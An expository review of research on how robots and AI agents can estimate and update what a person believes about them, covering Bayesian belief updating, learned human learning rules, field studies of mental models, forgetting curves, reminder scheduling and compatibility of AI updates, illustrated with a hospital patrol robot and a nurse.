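Someone who starts at 0.7, with a belief that carries as much weight as ten cases, should drop to 7/11, or 0.64, after one failure. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula requires, so in this example they would stop at about 0.67.

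The average is misleading, though. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change from one trial to the next. Among the ratings that did change, the slope against the benchmark was 0.949, close to a full Bayesian step. People were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

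Biswas and colleagues are cautious about this result. Selecting the ratings that changed necessarily makes people look more responsive. An unchanged rating also doesn't show that a person learned nothing, because she may have rounded her answer or shifted too little to bother reporting it. Still, an agent that assumes everyone takes half a step will often be wrong about individuals. The 0.3 chance of inferring the rule avoids this error because it separates nurses who have taken the step from those who haven't.

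Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A person who ended one task with a rating 10 points higher began the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher, even though the system's accuracy differed between tasks. A nurse who has watched the robot find patients on the floor may therefore trust its door reports too much. She will also correct herself more slowly than the participants in this experiment, because they learned after every trial whether the system had been right, and she finds out only if she goes to look.

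### Learning the person's learning rule

People depart from perfect Bayesian learning in inconsistent ways, so *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) fits a learning rule to recordings of people learning instead of choosing one in advance. Its main example is a person steering a robot arm for the first time, who has the wrong idea of how it responds.

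The hidden state $\theta_H^t$ stands for what she believes at time $t$. It can describe the robot's physical properties, which makes it part of her model of the robot, but it can also describe her own goal or preferences. It changes according to

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\, x^{0:t+1},\, u_H^{0:t})$$

Here $x^{0:t+1}$ is the history of the robot and its surroundings up to the next moment, $u_H^{0:t}$ is the series of commands she has given, and $f_L$ is her learning rule. Tian and colleagues approximate this rule with a transformer, a neural network for processing sequences. The approximation is $f_L^\phi$, where $\phi$ is the network's adjustable weights.

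Nobody can record $\theta_H$, so the only evidence about it is what she does. The method assumes that she usually gives commands that would work well if her current beliefs were true:

$$P(u_H \mid x; \theta_H) = \frac{e^{Q_H(x, u_H; \theta_H)}}{\int e^{Q_H(x, \tilde u; \theta_H)}\, d\tilde u}$$

The function $Q_H$ is the total reward she would expect from giving command $u_H$ now and the best commands afterwards. The integral runs over every other command $\tilde u$ she could have given. Tian and colleagues then look for the network weights and starting beliefs that make the recorded commands as likely as possible:

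$$\max_{\phi,\, \theta_H^0} \; \sum_{\text{recordings}} \; \sum_{t} \log P(u_H^t \mid x^t; \theta_H^t)$$

with each $\theta_H^{t+1}$ following from $f_L^\phi$.

An operator might believe that a gesture moves the arm 10 centimetres when it only moves the arm 5. On her first attempt to reach a target 10 centimetres away, the arm would stop halfway. If her gestures then grow over the next few attempts, the most likely explanation is that her belief is shifting towards 5 centimetres, and how quickly they grow indicates how fast she learns.

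### Why the method needs a simpler world

The problem is too hard to solve in this form. To find $Q_H$ for one set of beliefs, a program has to work out the best course of action for someone who holds them. The beliefs change at every time step, so the program would have to repeat this for each step of every recording, and again after each adjustment to the network. It would also have to calculate how a slight change in the person's beliefs alters the probability of each command, because the network learns from these gradients.

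Tian and colleagues therefore use a *linear-quadratic* approximation. The next state becomes a linear function of the current state and the command, and the reward becomes a quadratic penalty on error and effort:

$$x^{t+1} = A x^t + B u_H^t, \qquad r_H = -x^\top W x - u_H^\top R u_H$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the robot moves, and $W$ and $R$ measure how much the person minds being off target and making an effort. Her beliefs are entries in these matrices. If she is learning how the robot responds to commands, for instance, $\theta_H$ is $B$.

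Control engineers solved this special case long ago. The future reward depends on a matrix $P_\theta$, which a program gets by solving a well-known equation (the Riccati equation), and

$$Q_H(x, u_H; \theta_H) = r_H(x, u_H) - (x')^\top P_\theta\, x'$$

where $x'$ is the state she expects next. This expression is quadratic in $u_H$, so her commands follow a normal distribution. Its mean is the best command under her current beliefs, $-K_\theta x$, with $K_\theta = (R + B^\top P_\theta B)^{-1} B^\top P_\theta A$. The difficult integral becomes a standard formula, and the slopes have formulas too.

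However, the method can only represent beliefs that fit into the matrices, such as how far an arm lags behind a gesture. The nurse's belief that "closed door" means "no path" does not fit. For beliefs like hers, an agent can keep a list of candidates or a large set of weighted guesses, known as a particle filter. Her behaviour is also much less informative than an operator's, because an operator steering an arm shows what she believes with every movement, while a nurse may respond to a door report only twice in a shift.

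### The simulated learners

A simulation has the advantage that the researchers know what the "person" believes. Tian and colleagues programmed three kinds of learner:

- The *gradient* learner shifts its belief a little in whichever direction makes the latest command more probable: $\theta_H^{t+1} = \theta_H^t + \eta \nabla_{\theta_H} P(u^t \mid x^t; \theta_H^t)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step.
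- The *threshold* learner does the same, but only if the gradient is larger than some value $\epsilon$. It ignores weak evidence.
- The *Bayesian* learner keeps a probability for every possible belief and updates it by $b^{t+1}(\theta_H) \propto P(u^t \mid x^t, \theta_H)\, b^t(\theta_H)$.

The command $u^t$ in these rules is the one the robot executed, which is the average of the learner's command and the robot's own. The threshold learner behaves much like the people in the rating experiment, who more often left their rating unchanged when an outcome was close to what they expected.

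The first set of simulations used the gradient and threshold learners, with 50 recordings for each task. One task was to keep a lunar lander upright, and the other was to steer a robot arm with a faulty motor that made it lag in one direction. As the network got better at predicting commands, its estimates of the learners' beliefs also got closer to their actual beliefs, although it had never seen them.

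The robot then used the learned rule to teach. It chose its share of each command to correct the learner's belief while interfering as little as possible. Both learners reached accurate beliefs much sooner than they did on their own or with random nudges, and about as soon as they did with a robot that knew their true learning rule. In three of the four cases, the robot stopped intervening once the learner's belief was accurate enough. It kept intervening only with the threshold learner on the robot arm, whose remaining error by then produced evidence too weak for that learner to notice.

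The second set of simulations used the gradient and Bayesian learners and was about the learner's own goals. In one task, a simulated person wanted to put an object on one of three trays, unaware that only one had room. A robot that modeled people as able to change their minds helped firmly at first and needed to help less later. A robot that treated the person's goal as fixed worked against her for a while and then gave up. These results are not evidence about a person's model of the robot. They also assume that the robot has correctly identified the best goal, which is risky for a machine that steers people towards its own choice.

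### Testing the learned rule on people

Tian and colleagues then repeated the teaching experiment with a real robot arm. People guided it to four targets in a diamond pattern by pointing a finger at a webcam. The software biased the arm in one of two directions, which in effect gave each person two unfamiliar robots. Twelve people supplied recordings for fitting the learning rule. Another ten took the test, each using one robot with teaching and the other without, for three attempts of about a minute.

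People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible command with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The teaching robot exaggerated its own bias early on, which made the bias easier to notice, and people steered closer to the ideal path afterwards.

However, nobody measured what these people believed about the robot. Their commands may have improved because they had a better model of it, or because they had got into the habit of pushing against the bias without knowing what caused it. Afterwards, they reported no more improvement in their control (p = 0.689) or understanding (p = 0.299) with teaching than without. Tian and colleagues suspect the sessions were too short for people to notice the difference.

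The learned rule is also an average over twelve people, and everyone in both groups had a technical background. Another weakness is that the network can make up for mistakes elsewhere in the method. If people plan only a moment ahead, for example, the network will still fit their commands by attributing beliefs they don't hold. This may not matter if the robot only has to predict the next command, but a robot that used those beliefs to explain itself would correct a mistake the person had never made.

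### Why first beliefs persist

A few minutes with a robot arm can't show how a person's model changes over weeks of ordinary use. In an early field study, *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put displays outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each display ran from green to red to show whether the manager was likely to welcome an interruption. The system predicted this from keyboard and mouse activity, sounds in the room and similar signals, using patterns it had learned from the managers' reports. Over six weeks, the researchers repeatedly interviewed eight people who worked for these managers about how they thought the system worked.

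The participants' ideas about what the system could sense improved. They named about two correct signals both at the beginning and at the end, but by the end they had dropped many of the wrong ones. Their ideas about how the system combined the signals hardly changed. Half of the participants had displays that also listed the most important signals at that moment, but this made little difference.

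One person believed throughout that the manager set the colour by remote control. When the display showed red although the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had finished her work but not yet pressed the button. The list of signals didn't change this belief either, because the person thought it was there to justify the manager's choice.

A Bayesian observer could hold on to a belief in the same way. If managers sometimes forget to press the button, the remote-control theory allows for any colour at any time, and no single reading is strong evidence against it. Similarly, a nurse who has decided that the robot's camera is faulty sees each new trolley as another fault. If she had a 0.3 chance of inferring the rule each time, the robot's estimate would reach 0.973 after five such events. If she decides after the first event that the camera is faulty, she learns nothing from the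 other four, and the estimate should stay at 0.888.

Using an agent can even replace a correct belief with a false one. Another of the office workers had a conversation in her manager's room, saw that the display didn't change, and wrongly concluded that the system didn't use sound.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, found a similar persistence among 62 people who used an internet radio service for five days. The service chose songs to suit them, and they could adjust its choices. Everyone had a short introduction to the controls, and half also spent 15 minutes learning how the service picked songs.

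The second group understood the service better on both the first day and the fifth, and neither group's score changed significantly in between. But among the people who hadn't had the extra lesson, confidence that they understood the service rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. By the end they were about as confident as the others, whose rating had gone from 5.6 to 5.3.

The radio service gave no reasons for its choices, so people had little chance to discover their mistakes. Kulesza and colleagues mention earlier work on gesture recognition in which repeated use did teach people how a system worked. First beliefs probably last longest when an agent's ordinary behaviour fits wrong beliefs roughly as well as right ones.

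### Five weeks on a hospital ward

The most relevant evidence for the nurse's case comes from a study of the patrol robot her story is modelled on. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nursing staff for five weeks while the robot worked on their unit around the clock. It entered 7,656 rooms and raised an alert when it detected a person on the floor, a person standing alone or a closed door. The real robot treated a door as closed when it found no path into the room, and staff could learn this by pressing a button for an explanation.

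The researchers distinguished *objective understanding*, which is how accurately people can answer questions about the robot or predict what it will do, from *subjective understanding*, which is how well they say they understand it. The radio study had also found that the two diverge. The questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions, and after each one people rated how sure they were of their answer. Staff completed it before and after an introductory tutorial and then every week, for a total of 105 questionnaires. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but only their trends are comparable, because a confidence of 0.5 is not equivalent to getting half the answers right.

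Some of the answers were impossible to find out without a particular experience. Gebellí and colleagues called a feature *learnable* for a person if she had had that experience:

| Experience | Features it made learnable |
|---|---|
| Attending the tutorial | What the "I handle it" button does (questions 1 and 4) |
| Working while the robot was running | What the robot does after a closed-door alarm (question 2) and what to do when something obstructs it (question 5) |
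| Asking for the relevant explanation | How it detects a standing person (question 3) or a closed door (question 6) |

The paper is inconsistent about which questions became learnable through work. Its text twice lists questions 2 and 4, but its table lists 2 and 5. The table must be right, because question 4 was already learnable from the tutorial. Questions 1 and 4 are almost identical as printed, so the tutorial's effect on learnable features may be limited to a single fact about one button.

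The main results were as follows, where "n.s." means that the change or correlation was not statistically significant:

| | Subjective, learnable | Subjective, not learnable | Objective, learnable | Objective, not learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | 0.14 to 0.53 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.30 (n.s.) |
| Up to one week of work, compared with a month or more | 0.36 to 0.58 (n.s.) | 0.27 to 0.45 (n.s.) | 0.30 to 0.37 (n.s.) | 0.20 to 0.17 (n.s.) |
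| Correlation with hours of use | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.10 (n.s.) | −0.40 |

The 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial became more confident about all topics, including those it had not covered. They became more accurate only on the topics it had covered, and still got fewer than half of those answers right. If no right answers became wrong, about a third of the wrong answers became right, well below the 0.8 chance of uptake assumed for the nurse. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tutorial introduced a whole system at once, while the nurse gets a single short explanation.

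After the tutorial, people who used the robot for more hours were more confident but not reliably more accurate. They were less accurate about features they had no way of learning. Gebellí and colleagues attribute this to robot behaviour that differs from what people intuitively expect, with nothing to correct those expectations. Another explanation is that the heavy users in this comparison may have been less curious from the start. Once a person asked how the robot detects closed doors, that question counted as learnable for her, so the heavy users left in the unlearnable group were those who had never asked.

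The differences by weeks worked were in the same direction as those by hours, but none was significant. Both comparisons also treat the questionnaires as independent, although the same staff filled them in repeatedly, which can make chance patterns look reliable. "Hours of use" is a rough measure because it counts time logged in to the phone app rather than time spent dealing with the robot. The weak correlation with accuracy does not rule out some learning from use that the study was too small to detect.

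Staff also reported how they knew each answer. Over the weeks, they increasingly credited their experience with the robot for knowledge they had earlier attributed to the tutorial. Many who were moderately sure of an answer said they were guessing.

### What the robot should count as evidence

The field study does not support raising the ward robot's estimate of how well the nurse understands the closed-door rule after every shift she works. Staff could not learn this rule by working near the robot, and those who had worked near it longer were more confident but gave worse answers. A better record would list the events that could have taught her something, such as the explanation she received and the trolley she walked past. Ordinary reports of closed doors should barely change the estimate.

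The robot should not rely on her own assessment of how well she understands it either. In the hospital and radio studies, people grew more confident without understanding more. The people who steered the robot arm controlled it better after teaching but didn't feel that they did. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they had used. They were rating the chatbot's ability, not their own understanding of how it works, but an agent could easily confuse the two.

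Suppose 70% of nurses who know the rule say they understand the door reports, and so do 60% of those who don't. If the nurse says she understands them, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she knows the rule by 7/6, and the robot's estimate rises from 0.888 to 0.902. If the robot instead sees her send a porter in response to a "closed door" alert, which 70% of informed nurses and 10% of uninformed ones do, the odds are multiplied by 7 and the estimate rises to 0.98.

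## Forgetting between sessions

The nurse now goes some time without dealing with the robot, perhaps because she is on leave or no trolley blocks a doorway. After one explanation and one trolley, the robot last estimated the probability that she knew its closed-door rule at 0.888. It has no new evidence about her, so any further change in the estimate must come from an assumption about how fast people forget.

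### The exponential curve

A *forgetting curve* gives the probability that something learned is still remembered after a given time. The simplest is exponential:

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $t$ is the time in days and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. With $\lambda = 0.05$, about 4.9% ($1 - e^{-0.05}$) of the nurses who still know the rule lose it each day. That share never changes, so a nurse who has remembered the rule for a month is as likely to lose it tomorrow as one who learned it today. The half-life, after which half of them have forgotten, is

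$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{0.05} \approx 13.9 \text{ days}$$

The curve applies to someone who knew the rule to begin with, so the robot has to multiply the curve's value by its estimate of the probability that the person knew the rule. After 7 days the estimate falls to $0.888 \times e^{-0.35} = 0.626$, and after 30 days to 0.198.

The second figure looks wrong. It is lower than 0.2, the robot's estimate before it had explained anything, and an explanation shouldn't leave the nurse less likely to know the rule than a colleague who never heard it. The trouble is that the curve falls to zero, although some nurses know the rule without the robot's help. If forgetting returns her to the first guess instead, the estimate is

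$$p_t = 0.2 + (0.888 - 0.2)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

which gives 0.685 after 7 days and 0.354 after 30. Two different assumptions lead to this formula. The 0.2 could stand for nurses who have known the rule so long that they won't forget it, in which case only the newer knowledge fades. Or nurses could forget the rule at a rate of 0.04 a day and pick it up from colleagues at 0.01 a day, which balances out at 0.2.

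Either way, the result depends heavily on $\lambda$, whose value is invented. The first nurse example gave her a 0.05 chance of forgetting per week, not per day. At that rate, and with no help from colleagues, the estimate would still be 0.71 after 30 days.

### Power-law forgetting

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables in 1879 and 1880. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) notes that he fitted a power function to his data in 1880 and a logarithmic one in 1885, though engineers often credit him with the exponential curve. His published curve showed *savings*, the share of the original effort he was spared when he relearned a list, rather than the probability of remembering. If a list took 25 repetitions at first and 20 the next time, the savings were 20%. People can show savings on material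 they can't recall, so a nurse who has forgotten the rule may need only a short reminder.

Murre and Dros also repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment. Dros spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days. His curve resembled Ebbinghaus's, and both probably have a small upward jump at 24 hours. The replication makes it less likely that Ebbinghaus had an unusual memory, but two people are too few to show how much memory varies from person to person.

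According to *Retroactive interference model of forgetting*, most later studies have found that a power law describes forgetting well. Retention after time $\tau$ is then proportional to $\tau^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ generally above 0.1. In one study, $\alpha$ rose from about 0.1 to about 0.5 as time passed. The shape of the forgetting curve is still open to dispute. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, a survey of research on retention, lists the best-fitting functions from an earlier comparison, which include both a power function and an exponential in the square root of time.

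A pure power law gives an infinite value at time zero. A version in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* avoids this by using $(1+t)^{-a}$, multiplied by the initial strength of the memory. With $a = 0.168$, it agrees with the nurse's exponential curve at 7 days, but not before or after:

| Days without contact | Exponential, falling to zero | Exponential, falling to 0.2 | Power law |
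|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.790 |
| 7 | 0.626 | 0.685 | 0.626 |
| 30 | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.498 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 0.208 | 0.416 |

Under the power law, people forget a lot on the first day and then less and less, so anything they still remember after a month they will probably remember a month later. If a robot checked its nurses' knowledge only after a week, both curves would fit equally well. After a month, the robot would estimate either that a nurse had probably forgotten the rule or that the odds were about even, depending on which curve its designers had chosen.

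Differences between people also slow the average decline. If half the nurses lose the rule at a rate of 0.01 a day and the other half at 0.1, 71% of those who knew it still do after a week, almost the same as with a single rate of 0.05. After 30 days, 40% still know it, compared with 22% with the single rate, because most of the nurses who remember are slow forgetters. A robot that doesn't know how good a particular nurse's memory is should therefore expect her knowledge to last longer than a single average rate implies.

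### How use lengthens memory

None of these curves allows for practice. In the Leitner system, a way of studying with flashcards, a learner who remembers a card after one day next sees it after two days, then four, then eight. A mistake moves the card back to a shorter interval. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, generalise this idea in a method called half-life regression, which they built for the language app Duolingo:

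$$p = 2^{-\Delta/h}, \qquad h = 2^{\Theta \cdot x}$$

The first formula is the exponential curve again, with $\Delta$ for the time since the learner last practised a word. The second calculates the half-life from the learner's history. The list $x$ records how often she has seen the word and got it right or wrong, and the weights $\Theta$ determine how much each count matters. If the weight on correct answers is 1, each correct answer doubles the half-life.

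Settles and Meeder fitted the weights to 12.9 million records of students practising words, holding back a tenth of them for testing. The predicted recall rate was off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner system and 0.175 for predicting the average recall rate of 0.859 every time. The method predicted how much students remembered overall well, but it was poor at identifying what they had forgotten. Given one word that a student had recalled and one she hadn't, it gave the recalled word the higher probability only 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 54.2% for the Leitner system. Settles and Meeder didn't test a power law, so their results don't favour the exponential shape over it.

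When the nurse uses the rule, the ward robot should update both its estimate and her half-life. If she sends a porter after a "closed door" alert, the estimate rises to 0.98, as before. If using the rule also doubles her half-life to 27.7 days, the estimate 30 days later is 0.46. If the robot updated only the estimate, it would be 0.22 by then.

Tutoring software faces a similar problem when it estimates which skills a student has mastered, a task called knowledge tracing. A standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either known or unknown, just as the robot treats the rule. In its usual form, it assumes that students never forget. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) notes that once such a program estimates that a student knows a skill, even a long run of wrong answers can't change that estimate. Adding a probability $F$ of forgetting at each step fixes this, and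 makes the chance of having forgotten after $n$ steps $1 - (1-F)^n$. With steps of one day and $F = 0.049$, this formula reproduces the exponential curve for the nurse.

Later methods use different forgetting curves. Some methods covered in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) let mastery decay exponentially. *HiTSKT* (2022) makes the influence of earlier practice sessions fade by a power law, and *MemoryKT* (2025) uses a separate curve for each student and concept. All of them learn from a stream of marked exercises. Gebellí and colleagues point out that people who work with a robot provide much less feedback, and that asking for more interrupts them.

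### A robot that records what it has explained

Gebellí and colleagues built the exponential curve into their system for explaining the ward robot to hospital staff. The system uses large language models, programs trained to produce text, and keeps a separate memory for each person. The most successful version works as follows:

1. After each explanation, a language model lists what the person should have learned from it, in short sentences such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles".
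2. The system stores each sentence with the date and an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its meaning. If the sentence means nearly the same as one already in memory, it replaces the old one and the date starts afresh.
3. When the person asks a question, a language model writes a full explanation from the robot's recent logs.
4. The system compares this explanation with the stored sentences and retrieves those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If it finds none, the person receives the full explanation.
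5. For each sentence it retrieves, the system calculates $P = e^{-\lambda t}$ from the date and turns the result into words. A probability above 0.9 becomes "very likely", and the time becomes a phrase such as "a few days ago".
6. The system weights the probabilities by similarity and chooses one of four instructions, from a complete explanation to a very short summary. A second language model rewrites the explanation accordingly and may refer to what the person already knows.

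Two simpler versions use a single language model and search the memory with either the person's question or the robot's logs. The question is a poor search query because the same question can call for different answers. If someone asks why the robot didn't pick up an apple, the robot may have been unable to reach the apple or may not have seen it.

To test the system, Gebellí and colleagues simulated people asking this robot and a kitchen assistant about seven topics each. Each simulated person asked about two topics, then asked another question a week or a month later, either about one of the same topics or about a new one. The researchers measured how much shorter the later explanation was than one written for somebody with an empty memory, which averaged 509 characters. For the version described above, the reductions were:

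| Similarity threshold | Known topic, 1 week | Known topic, 1 month | New topic, 1 week | New topic, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrieves everything) | 43% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Low | 44% | 37% | 24% | 24% |
| Middle | 39% | 26% | 3% | 4% |
| High | 17% | 10% | 2% | 2% |

With the middle threshold, the system shortened explanations of topics the person already knew and left the others almost intact. Without a threshold, it also cut explanations of things the person had never heard about. However, with the middle threshold the search finds only about half of the relevant sentences. When it misses them, the system may explain in full something the person already knows, which is safer than explaining too little.

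The drop from 39% to 26% shows that the system follows its forgetting curve. The users were simulated and had no memories that could fade, so the drop isn't evidence that the curve describes people. Gebellí and colleagues give no value for $\lambda$ and didn't fit one to anyone's recall. They suggest adjusting it for different types of user, such as young or elderly adults, but that would also require data.

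The memory contains only what the robot has explained, so it misses any rule the nurse learned from a colleague or worked out from a trolley. The curve also starts at 1, as if she took in every explanation. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this system would put her chance of knowing the rule a week after an explanation at 0.705 instead of 0.626. Gebellí and colleagues propose adding other sources of knowledge, each with its own starting probability. When a concept comes up again, their design resets the date but never changes $\lambda$, so it models a nurse who has heard the rule five times as forgetting it as fast as one who has heard it once.

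### What drivers forget about their cars

Studies of adaptive cruise control give some idea of what people forget about a real machine. The system holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors don't work in every situation, so the driver has to know when to take over.

In the doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another had read one that left out its problems, and a third had read one that included extra problems that never occurred. With experience, the other two groups' models converged on that of the correctly informed group. Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their models.

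The drivers' behaviour changed too. Drivers who expected trouble spent less time on a visual task they had to do while driving. The group warned about non-existent problems was already less cautious on the second drive.

For that group, losing the extra problems was an improvement, since the simulated system didn't have them. The forgetting in the same project's road study is more worrying. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car along the same route ten times in two months. Real limitations that they didn't encounter again tended to disappear from their mental models. Trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours, and didn't decline later, so the drivers' trust didn't reveal that they had lost part of their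 knowledge.

These drivers may not have forgotten anything. They may have concluded from uneventful drives that the manual was too cautious. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that the system has a certain limitation, which she would expect to show up on one drive in five. If she makes ten drives on one route without seeing it and treats them as independent tests, Bayes' rule reduces her confidence to 49%, even though she remembers the manual perfectly. She would be wrong to treat them as independent, but that is an error of inference, not memory.

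An agent would need to distinguish forgetting from inference, because forgetting depends on how many days pass and inference on the number of drives. A person who left the car in a garage for two months would show only forgetting. Both studies spread the drives over weeks, so their results mix the two. On the ward, a nurse who gets daily alerts about doors that really are closed might lose the path rule faster than one on holiday.

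Experience improves people's understanding of a system when they do meet its limitations. In a simulator study by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety organisation, drivers encountered situations that adaptive cruise control handles badly, and their understanding improved over four sessions. The foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers*, a study of 39 people who had recently bought cars with adaptive cruise control, recommends that training focus on the system's limitations, which are often the weaker part of drivers' knowledge.

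The five-week study of hospital ward staff can't separate the effects either, because the staff kept working around the robot between questionnaires.

### Forgetting or hurried teaching?

Poor performance on something taught earlier can look like forgetting but have another cause. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a delivery robot could teach people its priorities by example. The robot's penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking a step. In the first example, it makes a two-step detour around mud, which teaches people that mud carries a penalty. They may then expect it to make a four-step detour too, so in the next example it drives straight through the mud instead, which shows them that the penalty has a limit.

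The method keeps a model of what the person believes after each example and picks the next one to differ as much as possible from what she expects. Compared with choosing examples without this model, it improved people's predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones. The same researchers, Lee, Simmons and Admoni, later wrote in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) that people in that study had done better on concepts taught late and worse on concepts taught early. They suggest that the teaching may have moved on too quickly.

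That explanation is more plausible than forgetting. Both ways of choosing examples left time for people to forget before the tests, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain why one produced lower scores on early concepts. A third possibility is that people understood the early examples but the later ones confused them. Someone who has just seen the robot drive through mud may wrongly expect it to do so even where a short detour is available.

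Since people were tested only after seeing all the examples, the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing people right after the early examples and again at the end would help. Those who failed both tests probably never understood the concept, while those who passed only the first had either forgotten it or become confused. The 2022 result gives no basis for choosing a value of $\lambda$, and an agent that interpreted it as forgetting would schedule reminders when it should have taught more slowly.

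### When to remind

Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers periodically of limitations they haven't met. Gebellí and colleagues' system makes its explanations more detailed again as the person's knowledge fades, but only explains if the person asks. A nurse who has forgotten the closed-door rule may see no reason to ask, so the robot would have to remind her unprompted.

The robot can use the forgetting curve to decide when to remind a nurse. Suppose it reminds her whenever its estimate of the probability that she remembers falls to 0.5. From 0.888, with $\lambda = 0.05$ and no help from colleagues, that takes 11.5 days. If the reminder has a 0.8 chance of teaching a nurse who has forgotten, the estimate rises to 0.9. With an unchanged half-life, it falls back to 0.5 after 11.8 days, and the nurse receives seven reminders in the first 90 days. If each reminder doubles the half-life,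 the next intervals are 23.5 and 47 days, and she receives three. The limit of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a sensible limit would depend on how much harm a missed trolley does and how much the reminders annoy her.

When a person has several things to remember, the robot also has to choose which to mention. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows why choosing the item the person is most likely to have forgotten can waste a reminder. Its method uses a forgetting curve like Duolingo's and tries to maximize the average probability of recall over all items and the whole teaching period. Finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, so at each step the method picks the item that would raise this average most.

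The difference is easy to see with two facts on the ward. The robot thinks the nurse has a 0.6 chance of remembering the closed-door rule, which she forgets at 0.05 a day. It thinks she has a 0.2 chance of remembering how long an overheated motor needs to cool, a detail she forgets at 0.5 a day. If a reminder restores the probability to 1 and leaves the rate unchanged, it raises the average over the next 30 days by

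$$(1-p)\,\frac{1 - e^{-30\lambda}}{30\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the current probability. The gain is 0.21 for the closed-door rule and 0.05 for the motor. The nurse is more likely to have forgotten the cooling time, but she would soon forget it again, so the robot should remind her of the rule and send the cooling time when a motor overheats.

Hunziker and colleagues tested their method on people learning 15 items from 40 flashcards, with a quiz before and after. Among 80 people learning German words, the proportion of correct answers rose by 0.57 with their method, 0.49 when the program always showed the item with the lowest predicted recall, and 0.46 when it went through the items in a fixed order. Among 320 people learning to recognise animals, the gains were 0.48, 0.41 and 0.39. The difference from the lowest-recall method was statistically significant only for the animals (p = 0.0017,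 against p = 0.065 for the words). Both significance tests counted each person's answer for each item as an independent observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The sessions also lasted only 25 minutes, and the researchers chose the memory parameters in advance instead of fitting them to the learners. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method of choosing between items than for any schedule measured in days or weeks. Flashcards have another advantage over a message to a nurse's phone, because the learner has to answer before seeing the solution, which lets the program record whether she remembered. The robot can infer almost nothing about a nurse's memory from a reminder she reads and dismisses.

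## When the agent changes while the person is learning

So far, the ward robot has kept the same rule about doors, and only the nurse's knowledge of the rule has changed. Now suppose the manufacturer updates the robot's software and nobody tells the staff. Before the update, the robot reported "closed door" whenever it found no path into a room. Now it reports "closed door" only when the door is closed, and "blocked doorway" when a linen trolley is in the way.

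The nurses who knew the old rule now have a wrong model, and some of them will send porters to doorways that nothing blocks. Without learning anything, the nurses who always took "closed door" literally have ended up with a correct model.

The robot's last estimate of the probability that this nurse knew the old rule was 0.98. The update doesn't change her beliefs, so this is still a good estimate of the probability that she believes the old rule. But if the robot's memory contains only the entry "understands door reports: 0.98", the robot will treat her as well informed even though the update has made her belief wrong. It needs to record what she believes, not whether she is right. When she sends a porter in response to a "closed door" alert, the odds that she follows the old rule still rise sevenfold, but following that rule is now a mistake.

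### Updates that improve an AI system and hurt the team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She may now make worse decisions, even though the new version is more accurate.

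To measure this problem, let $h_1$ be the old version and $h_2$ the new one, and let $A(x, h(x))$ be 1 if a version recommends the right action in case $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct recommendations that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))\, A(x, h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))}$$

An update with a score of 1 is *globally compatible*, because it adds no errors for anyone. An update meets a weaker condition, being *locally compatible* with a particular user's model, if it adds no errors in the cases where she trusts the system.

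Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 85. If the new version's 15 errors were all errors before, the score is 1. If all 15 are new, both versions are right in 65 cases, and the score is 65/80, or 0.81. An update can therefore get a seemingly high score even when it makes every exception the person has learned out of date.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of such updates in an online game. Players judged 150 box-like objects with advice from a simulated assistant called Marvin. They earned 4 cents if they accepted Marvin's label and it was right, and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The true labels were random, so the only way to score well was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

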